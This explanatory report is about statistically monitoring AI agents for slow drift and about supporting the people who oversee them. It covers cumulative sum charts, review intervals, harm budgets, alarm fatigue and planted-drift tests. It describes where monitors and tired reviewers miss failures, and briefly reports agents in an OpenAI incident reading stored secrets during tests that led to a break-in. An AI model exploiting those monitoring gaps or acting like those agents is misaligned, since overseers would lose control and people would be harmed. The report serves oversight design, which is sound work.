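Organisations can count some harms without putting a price on them. A clinic might record how often an agent books a patient with the wrong specialist. For counts of rare events, Bourazas gives a different allowance. If the normal rate is λ₀ and the rate one wants to catch is λ₁, then

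k = (λ₁ − λ₀) / (ln λ₁ − ln λ₀)

If two wrong bookings a week are normal and the clinic wants to catch a rise to four, the allowance is 2/ln 2, or about 2.9. A week with three wrong bookings raises the total by 0.1, and a week with six raises it by 3.1.

A total can still hide harm to a particular group. If the clinic's agent makes fewer mistakes overall but more with patients who speak little English, the chart will show an improvement. Charting groups separately can reveal this, although small groups provide less evidence and each extra chart adds false alarms.

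### How often to review what no chart measures

Some harms have no useful daily measure. For example, an agent's advice to customers might gradually become misleading in ways that someone can recognise only by reading a sample of conversations. For these harms, the overseer needs a review schedule instead of a numerical limit.

Suppose drifts start at an average rate of r per day, and each one causes damage that grows by b every day: b on the first day, 2b on the second, and so on. After s days the total is about bs²/2. A review costs c and always finds the drift, which someone corrects at once. If reviews take place every T days, a drift is equally likely to start at any time between two of them. The average of s² is then T²/3, and the average damage per drift is bT²/6. The expected cost per day of reviews and damage together is

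c/T + rbT²/6

More frequent reviews raise the first term and lower the second. The sum is smallest where the two effects balance, which calculus gives as

T = ∛(3c/(rb))

If a review costs $100, drifts start once every 100 days on average (r = 0.01) and a drift's daily damage grows by $10 each day, T is the cube root of 3,000, or about 14 days. Reviewing at that interval costs about $10.40 a day, including damage. Reviewing weekly would cost $15.10 a day, and reviewing every four weeks would cost $16.60.

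The organisation will seldom know how often drifts start, but because of the cube root, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two changes the review interval by only about a quarter. For the same reason, if an agent's failures are eight times rarer, the interval between its reviews should only double.

The assumption that every review finds the drift matters much more. Suppose each review independently has a 50% chance of finding it. Some drifts will then go unnoticed through two or three reviews while their damage grows. At the same interval, the average damage per drift is 13 times as large, and the optimal interval falls from 14 days to about 6. In practice, a drift usually becomes easier to see as it grows, so the effect should be smaller. But an organisation that hasn't measured how much its reviewers miss can easily schedule far too few reviews.

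The formula also assumes that drifts are rare enough not to overlap, that they start independently of the reviews, and that damage grows steadily. If the damage doubles every few days, or a single late discovery could ruin the company, the organisation should choose the longest interval at which it could survive a drift that starts just after a review, rather than minimise the average cost. If each day's damage is $10 more than the last and the maximum acceptable loss is $500, that interval is nine days.

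### Would charts have caught Bristol and Shipman?

The best-known real tests of this kind of monitoring concern deaths in British hospitals and general practice. *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) re-examined two cases. One was infant heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary between 1984 and 1995, where more children died than at comparable hospitals. The other was Harold Shipman, a family doctor convicted in 2000 of murdering 15 patients.

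They used a sequential probability ratio test, a close relative of the cumulative sum chart. After each outcome, the test compares how likely the results so far would be if the death rate were normal and if it were too high. It signals when the evidence for the higher rate passes a boundary. The test is risk-adjusted, meaning it accounts for how likely each patient was to die anyway, so the death of a patient with a good outlook counts for more than the death of one who was already very ill.

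With boundaries the researchers considered reasonable, the test could have signalled a problem in Bristol after the 1991 Cardiac Surgical Register was published. For Shipman, the same test could have signalled in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the source of the data and what the researchers compared him with. Police arrested him in 1998, so the later signal would have saved few lives, while the earlier one might have saved many.

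The researchers also applied the test to adult heart surgery by a team in London and found no significant departure from the expected results, which is some reassurance that it doesn't flag everyone. But they knew the outcome of the two scandals when they chose what to examine. In 1985, nobody would have known which doctor to look at, and anyone monitoring thousands of doctors would have had to investigate false alarms as well.

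*Shewhart's Forgotten Lessons*, a paper in *The Lancet*, also used the Bristol and Shipman cases, but to argue for ordinary control charts. Both kinds of chart depend on someone collecting the figures and choosing a fair comparison. This took substantial work for the Bristol public inquiry. Spiegelhalter (1999) had to review several sources of data critically before comparing the hospital with other specialist centres. An organisation that starts gathering such records only once it suspects an AI agent will lose much of the benefit of a sensitive chart.

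### Sequential tests for deployed AI

Researchers already use these methods to monitor AI in medicine. The 2025 review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* describes how researchers used a cumulative sum chart to look for changes in two sets of audio recordings used to detect COVID-19. The chart added up a measure of how much recent recordings differed from earlier ones. Such a chart can show that a system is receiving unfamiliar material before anyone knows whether its answers have got worse, although unfamiliar material does not always make them worse.

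*AgentAssay* (2026) describes a sequential probability ratio test for agents, which can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. One of its examples tests whether an agent completes 90% of its tasks or only 80%, with a 5% risk of failing a good agent and a 10% risk of passing a bad one. Each failed task adds 0.69 to the evidence against the agent, and each success subtracts 0.12. The agent fails the test if the total reaches 2.89 and passes if it falls to −2.25. An agent that failed its first five tasks would therefore fail the test, and one that completed its first 20 would pass. Stopping early saves effort before release, but a pass does not show how the agent will behave next month. The cumulative sum chart adapts the same method to continuous monitoring by resetting the total to zero whenever it favours normal behaviour.

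Many organisations use a cruder method, testing every day whether recent results differ significantly from earlier ones, as though that day's test were the only one. A 5% chance of a false alarm is reasonable for a single test, but 100 independent tests like it have a 99% chance of producing at least one false alarm. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a rolling test of this kind gave false alarms on 75% of streams in one dataset where nothing had changed, and on 67% in another.

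A better method allows people to check as often as they like while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a fixed level. It can be understood as a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the agent has changed, at odds that are fair if it hasn't. If the agent hasn't changed, the gambler has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching $20, however long the betting continues. Reaching $20 is therefore good evidence of a change. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that the guarantee holds no matter when or why people stop checking. It also describes newer tests that look only for harmful changes, so that harmless ones don't trigger an intervention.

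In *Who Drifted*, a test of this kind gave false alarms on only 3% of unchanged streams. It detected 97% of the changes in one dataset and 83% to 100% in the other. A method related to the cumulative sum chart also limited false alarms, but it needed calibration data and missed a subtle change. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) presents similar methods, as does *E-valuator* (2025) for checking agents' work. These methods are most useful where a false alarm has serious consequences and the organisation has little history from which to set a limit.

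If the refunds retailer uses an AI system to judge whether each refund was correct, a rise in reported overpayments could mean that the agent is making more mistakes or that the judge has become stricter. If the judge gradually becomes more lenient, it can hide the agent's failures. *Who Drifted* also addresses this problem, for which the remedy is to test the judge separately against reference cases. The retailer could give the judge the same set of old refunds every week and compare its verdicts with answers people have already agreed on.

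### Watching many agents

If the retailer has a hundred agents, each with a separate chart that gives one false alarm every 930 days, it will get a false alarm about every nine days. To get only one every 930 days across all the agents, it would have to raise each chart's limit from $500 to about $960. A lasting $100 rise in one agent's overpayments would then take 19 or 20 days to detect instead of 10.

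Separate charts also miss problems that affect every agent slightly. Suppose an update to the underlying model makes each of the hundred agents overpay by an extra $10 a day. According to JMP, a chart with these settings takes an average of 349 days to signal such a small rise. But the combined overpayments rise by $1,000 a day. If the agents' ordinary variations are independent, the combined total has a standard deviation of only $1,000, so a single chart of the total would detect the rise in about 10 days. The retailer needs both kinds of chart, because one badly failing agent can go unnoticed in the total.

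*Recursive Governance* (2026) simulated a monitor for 17 agents. The monitor flagged all seven agents that had drifted and none of the others. However, the drift was large, and the result depended on the definition of normal variation. With another method of setting the threshold, three healthy agents would have received a mild warning. Real agents may also affect one another, so several warnings could have a single cause.

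### A budget for harm that cannot be undone

A chart can signal only after enough evidence has accumulated. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) illustrates this with recordings of agents using tools. In one replay, each of 48 streams contained only four tasks. One monitor stopped 31 streams after an average of 2.7 tasks, but the other 17 ended before it signalled. Another monitor stopped streams sooner, after an average of 2.4 tasks, but let 23 finish. An average delay that covers only the failures caught in time makes a monitor look better than it is. The paper concludes that short deployments need limits on what the agent can access as well as checks while it runs.

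When harm is irreversible, an organisation can set a total budget for it. The organisation keeps a running total of every unit of harm, or every action that could cause it, with no allowance and no reset, and the agent has to stop when the total reaches the budget. A retailer might allow $15,000 of overpayments in 30 days. A healthy agent would use about $12,000 and almost never reach the limit. The drifting agent from the earlier example would reach it on about day 28, long after the chart had signalled. The budget is a poor detector, but it caps the loss even if the chart fails or nobody responds to it.

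That guarantee holds only if the system that carries out the actions enforces the budget. If a person enforces it, the agent can keep going until the person reacts. Suppose an agent may send no more than 1,000 e-mails to customers, it can send 20 a minute, and the overseer needs half an hour to stop it. The alert has to come by the 400th e-mail, because another 600 could go out before the overseer stops the agent. A limit on how many stored secrets OpenAI's agents could read would not have depended on how fast the company's responders were.

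A budget also needs to count the right thing. One that limits only the number of files an agent deletes could still let it delete the only copy of a company's accounts. If a single action could do unacceptable damage, the organisation should require approval for it or make it impossible. Budgets suit actions that can't be undone but are tolerable individually, such as sending e-mails, publishing posts or disclosing customers' details.

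Even an agent that is working properly will eventually use up some budgets, so someone has to decide whether to grant more. That person should see what the agent did with the last budget before approving the next one. If staff renew the budget automatically to keep work going, an agent with a limit of 1,000 e-mails can send 1,000 more each time, and the total is again unlimited.

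## How should alarms and stop rules be designed for the people who answer them?

An alarm prevents harm only if someone acts on it, and people soon learn how often alarms are worth acting on. When failures are rare, most alarms are false even if the detector is accurate.

Suppose a drift is under way on 1 agent-day in 1,000, where an agent-day is one agent working for one day. Suppose also that the alarm goes off on 90% of the days with a drift and 1% of the days without one. Over 10,000 agent-days, it goes off on 9 of the 10 days with a drift and about 100 of the days without one, so only 9 alarms in 109, or about 8%, are real.

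A retailer with 100 such agents would get about one false alarm a day and one real alarm every eleven days. Staff who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 92% of the time. They would also be slow to discover their mistakes, because a slow failure does little visible damage at first.

Reducing false alarms improves these odds far more than catching more drifts, which barely changes them. If the alarm caught every drift but gave false alarms as often as before, 9% of alarms would be real. If it kept its 90% detection rate but gave false alarms on only 0.1% of days, 47% would be real. A cumulative sum chart with one false alarm every 930 days is already close to that false alarm rate.

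The retailer could also run a second check on each alarm before it reaches a person. If the second check has the same error rates as the first and is independent of it, it passes on about 8 of the 9 real alarms and 1 of the 100 false ones, so almost 90% of the alarms people receive are real. One more drift goes unreported that day, but a drift that continues will probably set off the alarm again. The two checks need different evidence, because if both use refund totals, a busy week after Christmas will set off both.

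### Warnings that doctors stopped heeding

On 31 May 2015, Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston replaced its own electronic record system with a commercial one. Both systems warned clinicians who prescribed two drugs that interact badly. Wright, Aaron and colleagues (2018), in *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, compared six months of outpatient prescribing before the change with six months after it.

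After the system changed, warnings that interrupted the clinician rose from about 2 to about 11 per 100 drug orders. The share of these warnings that clinicians accepted, by cancelling or stopping one of the drugs, fell from 30.7% to 6.2%. For the most severe warnings, acceptance fell from 100% to 8.4%, but the earlier figure is misleading because the old system blocked those orders outright. For medium-severity warnings, which clinicians could override in both systems, acceptance fell from 29.3% to 7.5%.

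The new system gave many warnings about less important interactions, and clinicians may have been right to dismiss those. But they also became less willing to accept warnings about pairs of drugs that the old system had also flagged. For the antidepressant citalopram and the stomach drug omeprazole, acceptance fell from 29.6% to 8.9%.

The usual explanation is alarm fatigue, in which people who receive too many alarms, most of them unimportant, stop responding to the important ones. In March 2016 the hospital tested this by hiding the mildest warnings unless a clinician asked to see them. Interruptions about drug interactions fell by half, but acceptance of the most severe warnings rose only from 9.1% to 12.7%.

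Wright and colleagues conclude that the design of the warnings probably mattered more than their number. The old system blocked the worst combinations, required a reason for overriding a medium-severity warning, and showed the mildest warnings as a note on the screen. The new system interrupted clinicians for all three severity levels and let them dismiss a whole batch with one click. It also showed the warnings only when clinicians were signing the order, after they had done most of the work. An earlier study of the old system supports this explanation, because acceptance of medium-severity warnings rose from 10% to 29% when the hospital began treating the three levels differently.

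The 2016 change was a weaker test of alarm fatigue than it seems. Clinicians also received warnings about allergies, doses and other matters, so total medication warnings fell only from about 35 to 28 per 100 orders. They had also spent nine months learning to ignore the new system, and fewer interruptions may not have restored their trust in it.

Repeated alarms seem to do particular harm. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) covered 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that were repeats about the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no difference, and their response to newly introduced reminders did not fade with time.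 The study compared clinicians who may have differed in other ways, but its results suggest that a retailer should show an unresolved drift as one open case with an updated total instead of sending a new alarm every morning.

Alarms can still be useful. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found that alerts improved prescribing in 8 of 13 randomised trials. Ten of the 13 trials did not report whether patients fared better.

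People who use AI agents face similar problems. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. Reading those prompts more carefully would not have helped much, because the information was missing.

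### Can more oversight make a system less safe?

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models what happens when a reviewer gets tired. A program called a guard scores each action an agent proposes, allows the low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. Turan labelled 125 actions by hand, mostly difficult cases, and judged that 83 needed a person's approval or should never go ahead.

The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes at first, then gets worse with every review beyond a fixed capacity:

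r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here r is the chance of catching a dangerous action, n is the number of reviews so far and C is the capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, but the chance of catching one falls to a half by the 50th review and is a fifth from the 65th onwards.

If the guard sends very few actions to the reviewer, it lets many dangerous ones through. Sending more improves safety at first, but eventually the reviewer tires and misses enough additional dangerous actions to outweigh the gain.

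| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This curve comes from a model rather than human data. Turan assumed that reviewers tire in this way and never recover, and the result follows largely from that assumption. A break after every 25 reviews might remove the problem. The percentages also shouldn't guide anyone's settings, because with 1,250 actions instead of 125, sending 64% would mean 800 reviews, nearly all of them by an exhausted reviewer. The best percentage depends on how many cases a person can examine properly in a day, so an organisation needs to know that number.

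Turan also had a language model label the actions in three roles: cautious, pragmatic and strict about compliance. Agreement between the roles was 0.52 on the kappa statistic, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic role rated 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. If people differ even half as much, some "false alarms" are disputes about acceptable risk, though this result doesn't show how much people would disagree. An organisation can settle many of these disputes in advance by writing down which risks it will accept.

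The closest human evidence comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which followed 400 people over months as they repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. These reviewers approved 30.1% of submissions in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half, and wrote fewer comments as they gained experience. Over the same period, approval of code written by people in the same projects fell. The reviewers may have become less careful, but the agents' code may also have improved, and the study didn't measure its quality directly. It also didn't test whether people with fewer reviews to do would catch more defects.

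Limiting how many cases reach reviewers can help protect them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes capping the rate of escalations, which are cases an agent's controls refer to a person. If escalations exceed the cap, the agent loses some of its permissions or a second person has to approve its actions. Taking away permissions seems the better response to overload, because a second approver adds to the work. A retailer, for example, could restrict its agents to the simplest claims and let the other claims wait until staff catch up.

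### Showing the trend

A graph lets people see a change without remembering earlier readings. In *Modeling the Effect of Trend Information on Human Failure Detection and Diagnosis*, Owen (2010) tested this with 28 people who watched a simulated autopilot land a spacecraft on the moon. Each watched 60 one-minute descents, half of them with graphs of how the readings had changed.

Participants detected failures faster with the graphs, but they were right about whether there was a failure in about 80% of descents with or without the graphs. With the graphs, they correctly identified the type of failure 67% of the time, up from 57%. Three quarters of them also raised more false alarms, though the overall increase could have been chance.

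The most gradual failure was a fuel leak, and on two of the three approach paths the graphs did not help people detect it sooner. Owen suggests that people kept watching the graph to make sure there was a leak. The graphs also showed only what had happened so far, with no line for a normal descent, so people still had to remember what normal fuel use looked like.

Evidence from hospitals is also mixed. In a student thesis on anaesthesia monitors, van Amsterdam found no difference in response time between displays with and without trends. *The value of vital sign trends in predicting and monitoring clinical deterioration*, a systematic review, found only two relevant studies. In one, adding trends to patients' current readings made predictions only slightly more accurate.

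Some nurses interviewed for *Nurses’ experiences with continuous vital sign monitoring on the general surgical ward* had trouble reading trends because they didn't know what a normal one looked like. They also didn't know what to do when one reading deviated. A graph for overseers should therefore show the original baseline, the intervention threshold and the action the threshold requires. The best argument for including the baseline is that people's own idea of normal tends to shift. None of these studies tested such a graph.

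### Who may stop the agent, and by how much?

The Boston hospital's old system responded more strongly to more severe interactions. An organisation can do the same with an agent, because more false alarms are tolerable when the response is mild. Here is how the retailer might do it with the refunds chart.

| Signal | Response | If nobody resolves it in time |
|---|---|---|
| Chart total reaches $300 | Staff check 20 extra refunds within two working days | Treat it as a $500 signal |
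| Chart total reaches $500 | The agent pays only refunds under $30, and staff look for the cause by the end of the next working day | Pause the agent |
| The 30-day budget for overpayments runs out | The payment system pauses the agent | The agent stays paused until a named manager restarts it |

With one agent, the first signal would raise a false alarm about once every four months, which is tolerable if each one takes an hour to check. The last column matters most for a slow failure because, without deadlines, a small problem could stay at the lowest level for months while staff repeatedly noted it without acting on it.

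Someone also needs clear authority to act. The evidence is indirect. Students in a smoke-filled room did less when others were present, and several groups at OpenAI each saw part of the trouble without stopping the tests. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes recording every approval under a named person, so that others can trace careless approvals. This could backfire if the organisation also blames people who stop an agent unnecessarily. OpenAI has promised rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It makes sense to separate these powers. If any responder can stop an agent but only a named manager can restart it, a mistaken stop is easy to correct and nobody can quietly undo a justified one.

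### Reviews that need no alarm

A surgical ward in the Dutch city of Zwolle tried monitoring patients without alarms (Leenen, Rasing and colleagues, 2022, *Feasibility of wireless continuous monitoring of vital signs without using alarms*). The 56 patients wore a patch that measured heart rate and breathing every minute. Nurses looked at the trends every four hours, and doctors discussed them on morning rounds. The staff recognised all 17 deviating trends in time.

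Patients' readings can start to change 8 to 24 hours before a life-threatening event, so the four-hourly review gives nurses at least two chances to notice. But nurses documented their reviews in only 80.5% of shifts, even with a researcher coaching them on weekdays. The study also had no comparison group, and 17 trends are too few to prove that the method is reliable. Nurses who miss 16% of such trends on average would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of catching all 17.

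Scheduled reviews are useful for slow failures because nobody has to decide whether today looks bad enough to investigate. The organisation does need to notice when someone skips one.

Rotating the reviewers may help too. Mackworth's watchers stayed efficient when they alternated half-hour shifts, and Yu and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that no single person should review too much of an agent's code. A newcomer hasn't grown used to inflated refunds but also doesn't know what a normal refund is, so each handover should include the written baseline. The new person also needs an independent source of information, because the officers of the Royal Majesty took turns on watch but all consulted the same faulty receiver.

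Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty ways to support overseers. Some deliberately add friction, for example by making people record their own judgement before they see the agent's. A manager could write down the expected refund total for the week before opening the figures, which would make a gradual rise harder to accept. Others group related actions for review, which suits slow failures because a trend may be visible across a batch but not in any one action.

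Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks, regular practice at doing the work without AI, and overseers who don't benefit from approving the agent's output. A manager whose bonus depends on fast refunds should not be the only person who can pause the refunds agent. Another proposal is to monitor the overseers, for example by checking whether they spend less time on each review while approving just as much. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to improve the measure instead of the oversight.

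Their position paper does not test these measures on overseers of agents. Some of the measures could also conflict. Friction makes each review more thorough but longer, so an organisation that adds it without reducing the number of reviews may tire people sooner. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that agents act, whereas search engines return results for a person to judge, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The claim about speed is plausible but hard to test in advance.

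### Pause unless the alarm is false

When OpenAI sends out one of its most severe alerts, responders now have 30 minutes after being paged to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. In many organisations, someone who wants to stop work has to show that something is wrong. OpenAI's rule instead puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on the base rate and how much harm a pause does. If 8% of alerts are real, there are about 11 false ones for each real one. Pausing for every alert would still be worthwhile if stopping a real failure early prevented more than 11 times the harm caused by a needless pause. Responders will also clear many false alerts in time. If they cleared 90 of the 100 false alerts in the earlier example, that would leave 10 needless pauses and 9 justified ones.

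But the rule applies only after the most severe kind of alert. The OpenAI team that saw agents using a message board in late May apparently noticed it without an alert. Slow failures often begin with signs that look minor, so an organisation should also let anyone who sees something odd start the clock, and treat several minor alerts about the same behaviour as a severe one.

The definition of a false alarm also matters. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to a real cause and advised against stopping. They could not have shown that the activity hadn't happened, but they might have called the alert false because they thought the activity was acceptable. Responders should have to state what evidence clears an alert, and ideally someone who isn't running the test should confirm it.

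According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule it out. The full delay can therefore reach an hour, in which OpenAI's agents could read about 170 stored secrets at their average rate on 19 July. After the same incident, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that severe signals would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

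A shop's refunds agent doesn't need such a quick response. Staff could have until the end of the next working day to explain a signal, as long as the agent pauses if they don't. Pausing refunds mostly makes customers wait. The organisation has to work out a safe stopping point beforehand for an agent that is moving a database, because pausing it halfway could do damage.

### Should a machine do the watching?

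If people tire and get used to trouble, an organisation could replace the standby person with an automated monitor, which can examine every action at any hour without tiring. In Anthropic's experiment, an automatic classifier blocked most of the dangerous commands, while most people approved them. Some failures also happen too fast for a person to stop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" as a concern. OpenAI wants severe problems eventually to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person.

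These are strong arguments for using monitors, but a monitor covers only the work it runs on. OpenAI already had monitors in 2026, but it wasn't using them on the tests that led to the break-in. The company now requires them for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. A general rule like this is harder to overlook than a decision made project by project, though it doesn't cover less capable models.

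A monitor that checks every refund can still miss a slow failure if it only compares each one with a limit. Someone has to choose what the monitor measures and decide whether a new returns policy justifies a new baseline.

Automatic shutdown has the same base-rate problem. With the error rates from the start of this section, it would stop healthy agents about eleven times for every real drift. It therefore suits pauses that disrupt little and triggers that rarely occur in normal work. For other signals, the monitor could automatically reduce the agent's permissions and let a person decide whether to stop it.

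Someone must also supervise the monitor, because its silence may mean that it has stopped working, as the alarms in Ohio did in 2003. The supervisor is also a standby overseer, and the monitor may fail even less often than the agent does. But the supervisor has a definite check for part of the job, which is to compare the number of payments in the bank's records each day with the number the monitor examined. If 4,000 payments went out and the monitor examined 3,100, something is wrong, even if all 3,100 looked normal. A computer can also make this comparison and pause the agent when the numbers differ. Matching numbers show that the monitor ran, but not that it judged the payments correctly.

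## How can a standby overseer be tested before anyone relies on one?

An overseer with no recorded misses in a year may be very good, or may have had nothing to miss. If an agent starts to drift once every two years on average, at random times, there is a 61% chance (e^−0.5) that no drift will start in a given year. A manager who never opened the dashboard would therefore have a clean record in most years, and could have one in the other years too, because the record leaves out any slow failure that nobody has noticed.

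Safety engineers have the same problem with standby equipment, such as the inoperable high-level switch at Buncefield. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains that the chance of a hidden fault grows over time until something reveals it. Engineers therefore test the equipment at fixed intervals and calculate what fraction of the time it is likely to be out of action.

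### The arithmetic of standby equipment

Suppose a backstop becomes unfit at a constant rate of f times a year. Nobody can tell until the next test, which always reveals the fault and leads to a repair. The chance that the backstop is unfit t years after a test is 1 − e^(−ft). Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, average this chance over the interval between tests, T, which gives

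average unavailability = 1 − (1 − e^(−fT)) / (fT)

When fT is small, this is about fT/2, because the backstop has about an fT chance of failing between two tests, and a failure happens halfway through the interval on average. The table shows the results for a backstop that becomes unfit at a rate of 0.5 per year.

| Time between tests | fT/2 | Exact formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2% | 2% |
| 3 months | 6% | 6% |
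| 1 year | 25% | 21% |
| 5 years | 125% | 63% |

The shortcut is accurate for frequent tests but gives an impossible answer for very rare ones.

Most tests of a decent backstop find nothing wrong. Tested monthly, this one would pass about 23 times in a row, on average, before failing. An organisation that stopped testing after a year of passes would make the same mistake as one that trusted a record with no reported problems.

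The formula assumes that each test leaves the backstop working, but the tests at Buncefield did not. *Availability of Systems* (Zio, 2024) adds a term for this error. If 5% of tests leave the backstop disabled until the next test, it is unavailable at least 5% of the time, however often it is tested. With monthly tests, it is unavailable about 7% of the time in total.

Tests can also leave out part of the job. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* describes a valve that staff can test fully only every four years, when the plant shuts down. With that test alone, the valve is unavailable 3.2% of the time. Adding a partial test every three months reduces this to 1.5%, but even an hourly partial test would not reduce it below 1.4%, because the valve would still be checked for some faults only every four years.

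Many emergency drills for overseers are partial tests in this sense. A drill that begins with a phone call asking someone to stop the agent can test whether they answer, have the right password and can find the control, but not whether they would have noticed anything wrong without the call.

HSE also advises testing much more often than real emergencies occur, so that tests find faults before an emergency exposes them. If an agent drifts about once every two years, monthly tests easily meet this standard and yearly tests barely do.

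### Where a person differs from a switch

The formula suits the parts of an oversight arrangement that behave like equipment better than it suits the overseer's attention. Those parts can fail without anyone noticing until someone needs them, as when a password expires, a data feed stops, or an alert goes to someone who has left the company.

A standby overseer may catch a steep drift but miss a gentle one, so a pass-or-fail test like one for a switch isn't enough. The test has to measure how large a drift must be before the overseer catches it, and how long that takes.

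A person's readiness probably fails at an increasing rate, rather than the constant rate the standard formula assumes, because each uneventful month gives them less reason to look. Suppose the failure rate is zero just after a test and grows in proportion to the time since then. For short test intervals T, the average unavailability is then proportional to T² instead of T, so testing twice as often cuts it to a quarter instead of a half. If attention fades this way, frequent testing helps more than the standard formula suggests.

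Testing also changes the overseer, who will probably look harder for a while after missing a planted failure, as Mackworth's watchers did after a telephone call. But a debriefing does not reliably fix what caused the miss. If an overseer missed a drift because they had too much other work, they will still have too much after the debriefing.

The rate of 0.5 a year is only an example. An organisation has to estimate the rate for its own overseers, and it can do so only by testing them.

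### Planted threats at airports

Airports have long tested security officers with planted threats during ordinary work. In threat image projection, the X-ray system adds a prerecorded image of a bomb, gun or knife to the picture of a real passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. An officer who suspects a threat presses a button and immediately learns whether the system planted it. If it did, the officer inspects the bag again without the added image. The system also alerts officers when they miss a planted threat and records every result.

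In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted threat images shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. To test whether officers' scores on these images reflected their ability to detect real threats, they compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. The officers found 79% of these items. An officer whose score for planted images was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test.

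Scores on the planted images distinguished better officers from worse ones, but they overstated everyone's performance, because officers caught a larger share of planted images than of real items. The airport could use the scores to compare officers or track changes over time, but not to estimate how many real bombs officers would find.

Some planted images look artificial, which could explain part of the gap. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 600 images from an airport to 83 officers. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to the other items, which made it easier to spot. The researchers estimated that without this flaw the airport's officers would have missed 12.8% of planted threats instead of 11.7%. Leaving out threats planted in simple, uncluttered bags lowered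 the detection rate much more, by about 10 percentage points.

A planted drift could be too easy to detect if the organisation adds it to a month of unusually steady refunds, because it will stand out more than a real drift that begins during the Christmas rush.

### What planting does to expectations

Planted threats are also meant to help officers detect real ones, by making threats less rare. At the airport in Buser and colleagues' study, about 3% of bags contained a planted threat, while real bombs and guns were extremely rare. People miss fewer targets when targets are common, but this may be because they report a target more often whether or not one is there.

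Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested this with volunteers who searched simplified images for a letter or a fuzzy disc standing in for a tumour. Only 4% of the ordinary images contained a target. In one arrangement, two people checked every image. In the other, one person checked each image, and the researchers used the time saved to add images that always contained a target, which raised the overall share with targets to 44%. The researchers told the volunteers about the extra images and their purpose.

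The extra images led to more hits but also more false alarms, with no convincing gain in sensitivity. In the experiment with letters, people also searched longer before deciding that an image was clear, an average of 22.8 seconds instead of 13.5. Each experiment had only 14 people doing the initial searches, so it could have missed a modest gain in sensitivity. But the planted targets did change people's behaviour, even without deception.

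Feedback also affects expectations. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which people saw a short burst of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer. Afterwards they were readier to report targets, even though targets had become rare again. But constant feedback during a long search for rare targets tends to make people more reluctant to report them, because it keeps confirming that there was nothing to find. Telling overseers how they did on planted drifts will therefore probably make them readier to report, but also congratulating them on every quiet week might make them more reluctant.

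Chen and Howe note that the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen trials. A score taken during frequent planting therefore measures how overseers perform while the planting continues, and it may not hold after the planting stops.

### Planting a slow drift

An airport can plant a threat in a single picture, but a slow failure has to develop over days or weeks. The retailer whose agent normally overpays refunds by $400 a day could plant drifts in which the overpayment grows by $5, $10, $20 or $40 each day, some after two weeks of reliable work and others after two or six months. Comparing results across the rates of growth and the lengths of the reliable periods would show what kind of drift overseers can catch and how quickly their attention fades.

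The simplest method is to copy real refund records, increase some of the payments in the copy, and show the altered records on the overseer's usual dashboard. Customers still get the correct refunds, and someone else watches the real records during the test. This method gives the retailer exact control over how quickly the overpayments grow. Alternatively, the retailer could run a copy of the agent in a sandbox, a closed test environment where no money moves, and instruct it to become slightly more generous each day. Unlike the altered records, a sandbox lets the overseer stop the agent and find out whether the stop control works.

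The planted drift should appear in every source the overseer might consult. If the refund log shows rising payments but the bank statement doesn't, an overseer who compares the two will find the mismatch and look for a bookkeeping error instead of the drift. The test would then penalise comparing sources, a habit that could have saved the Royal Majesty.

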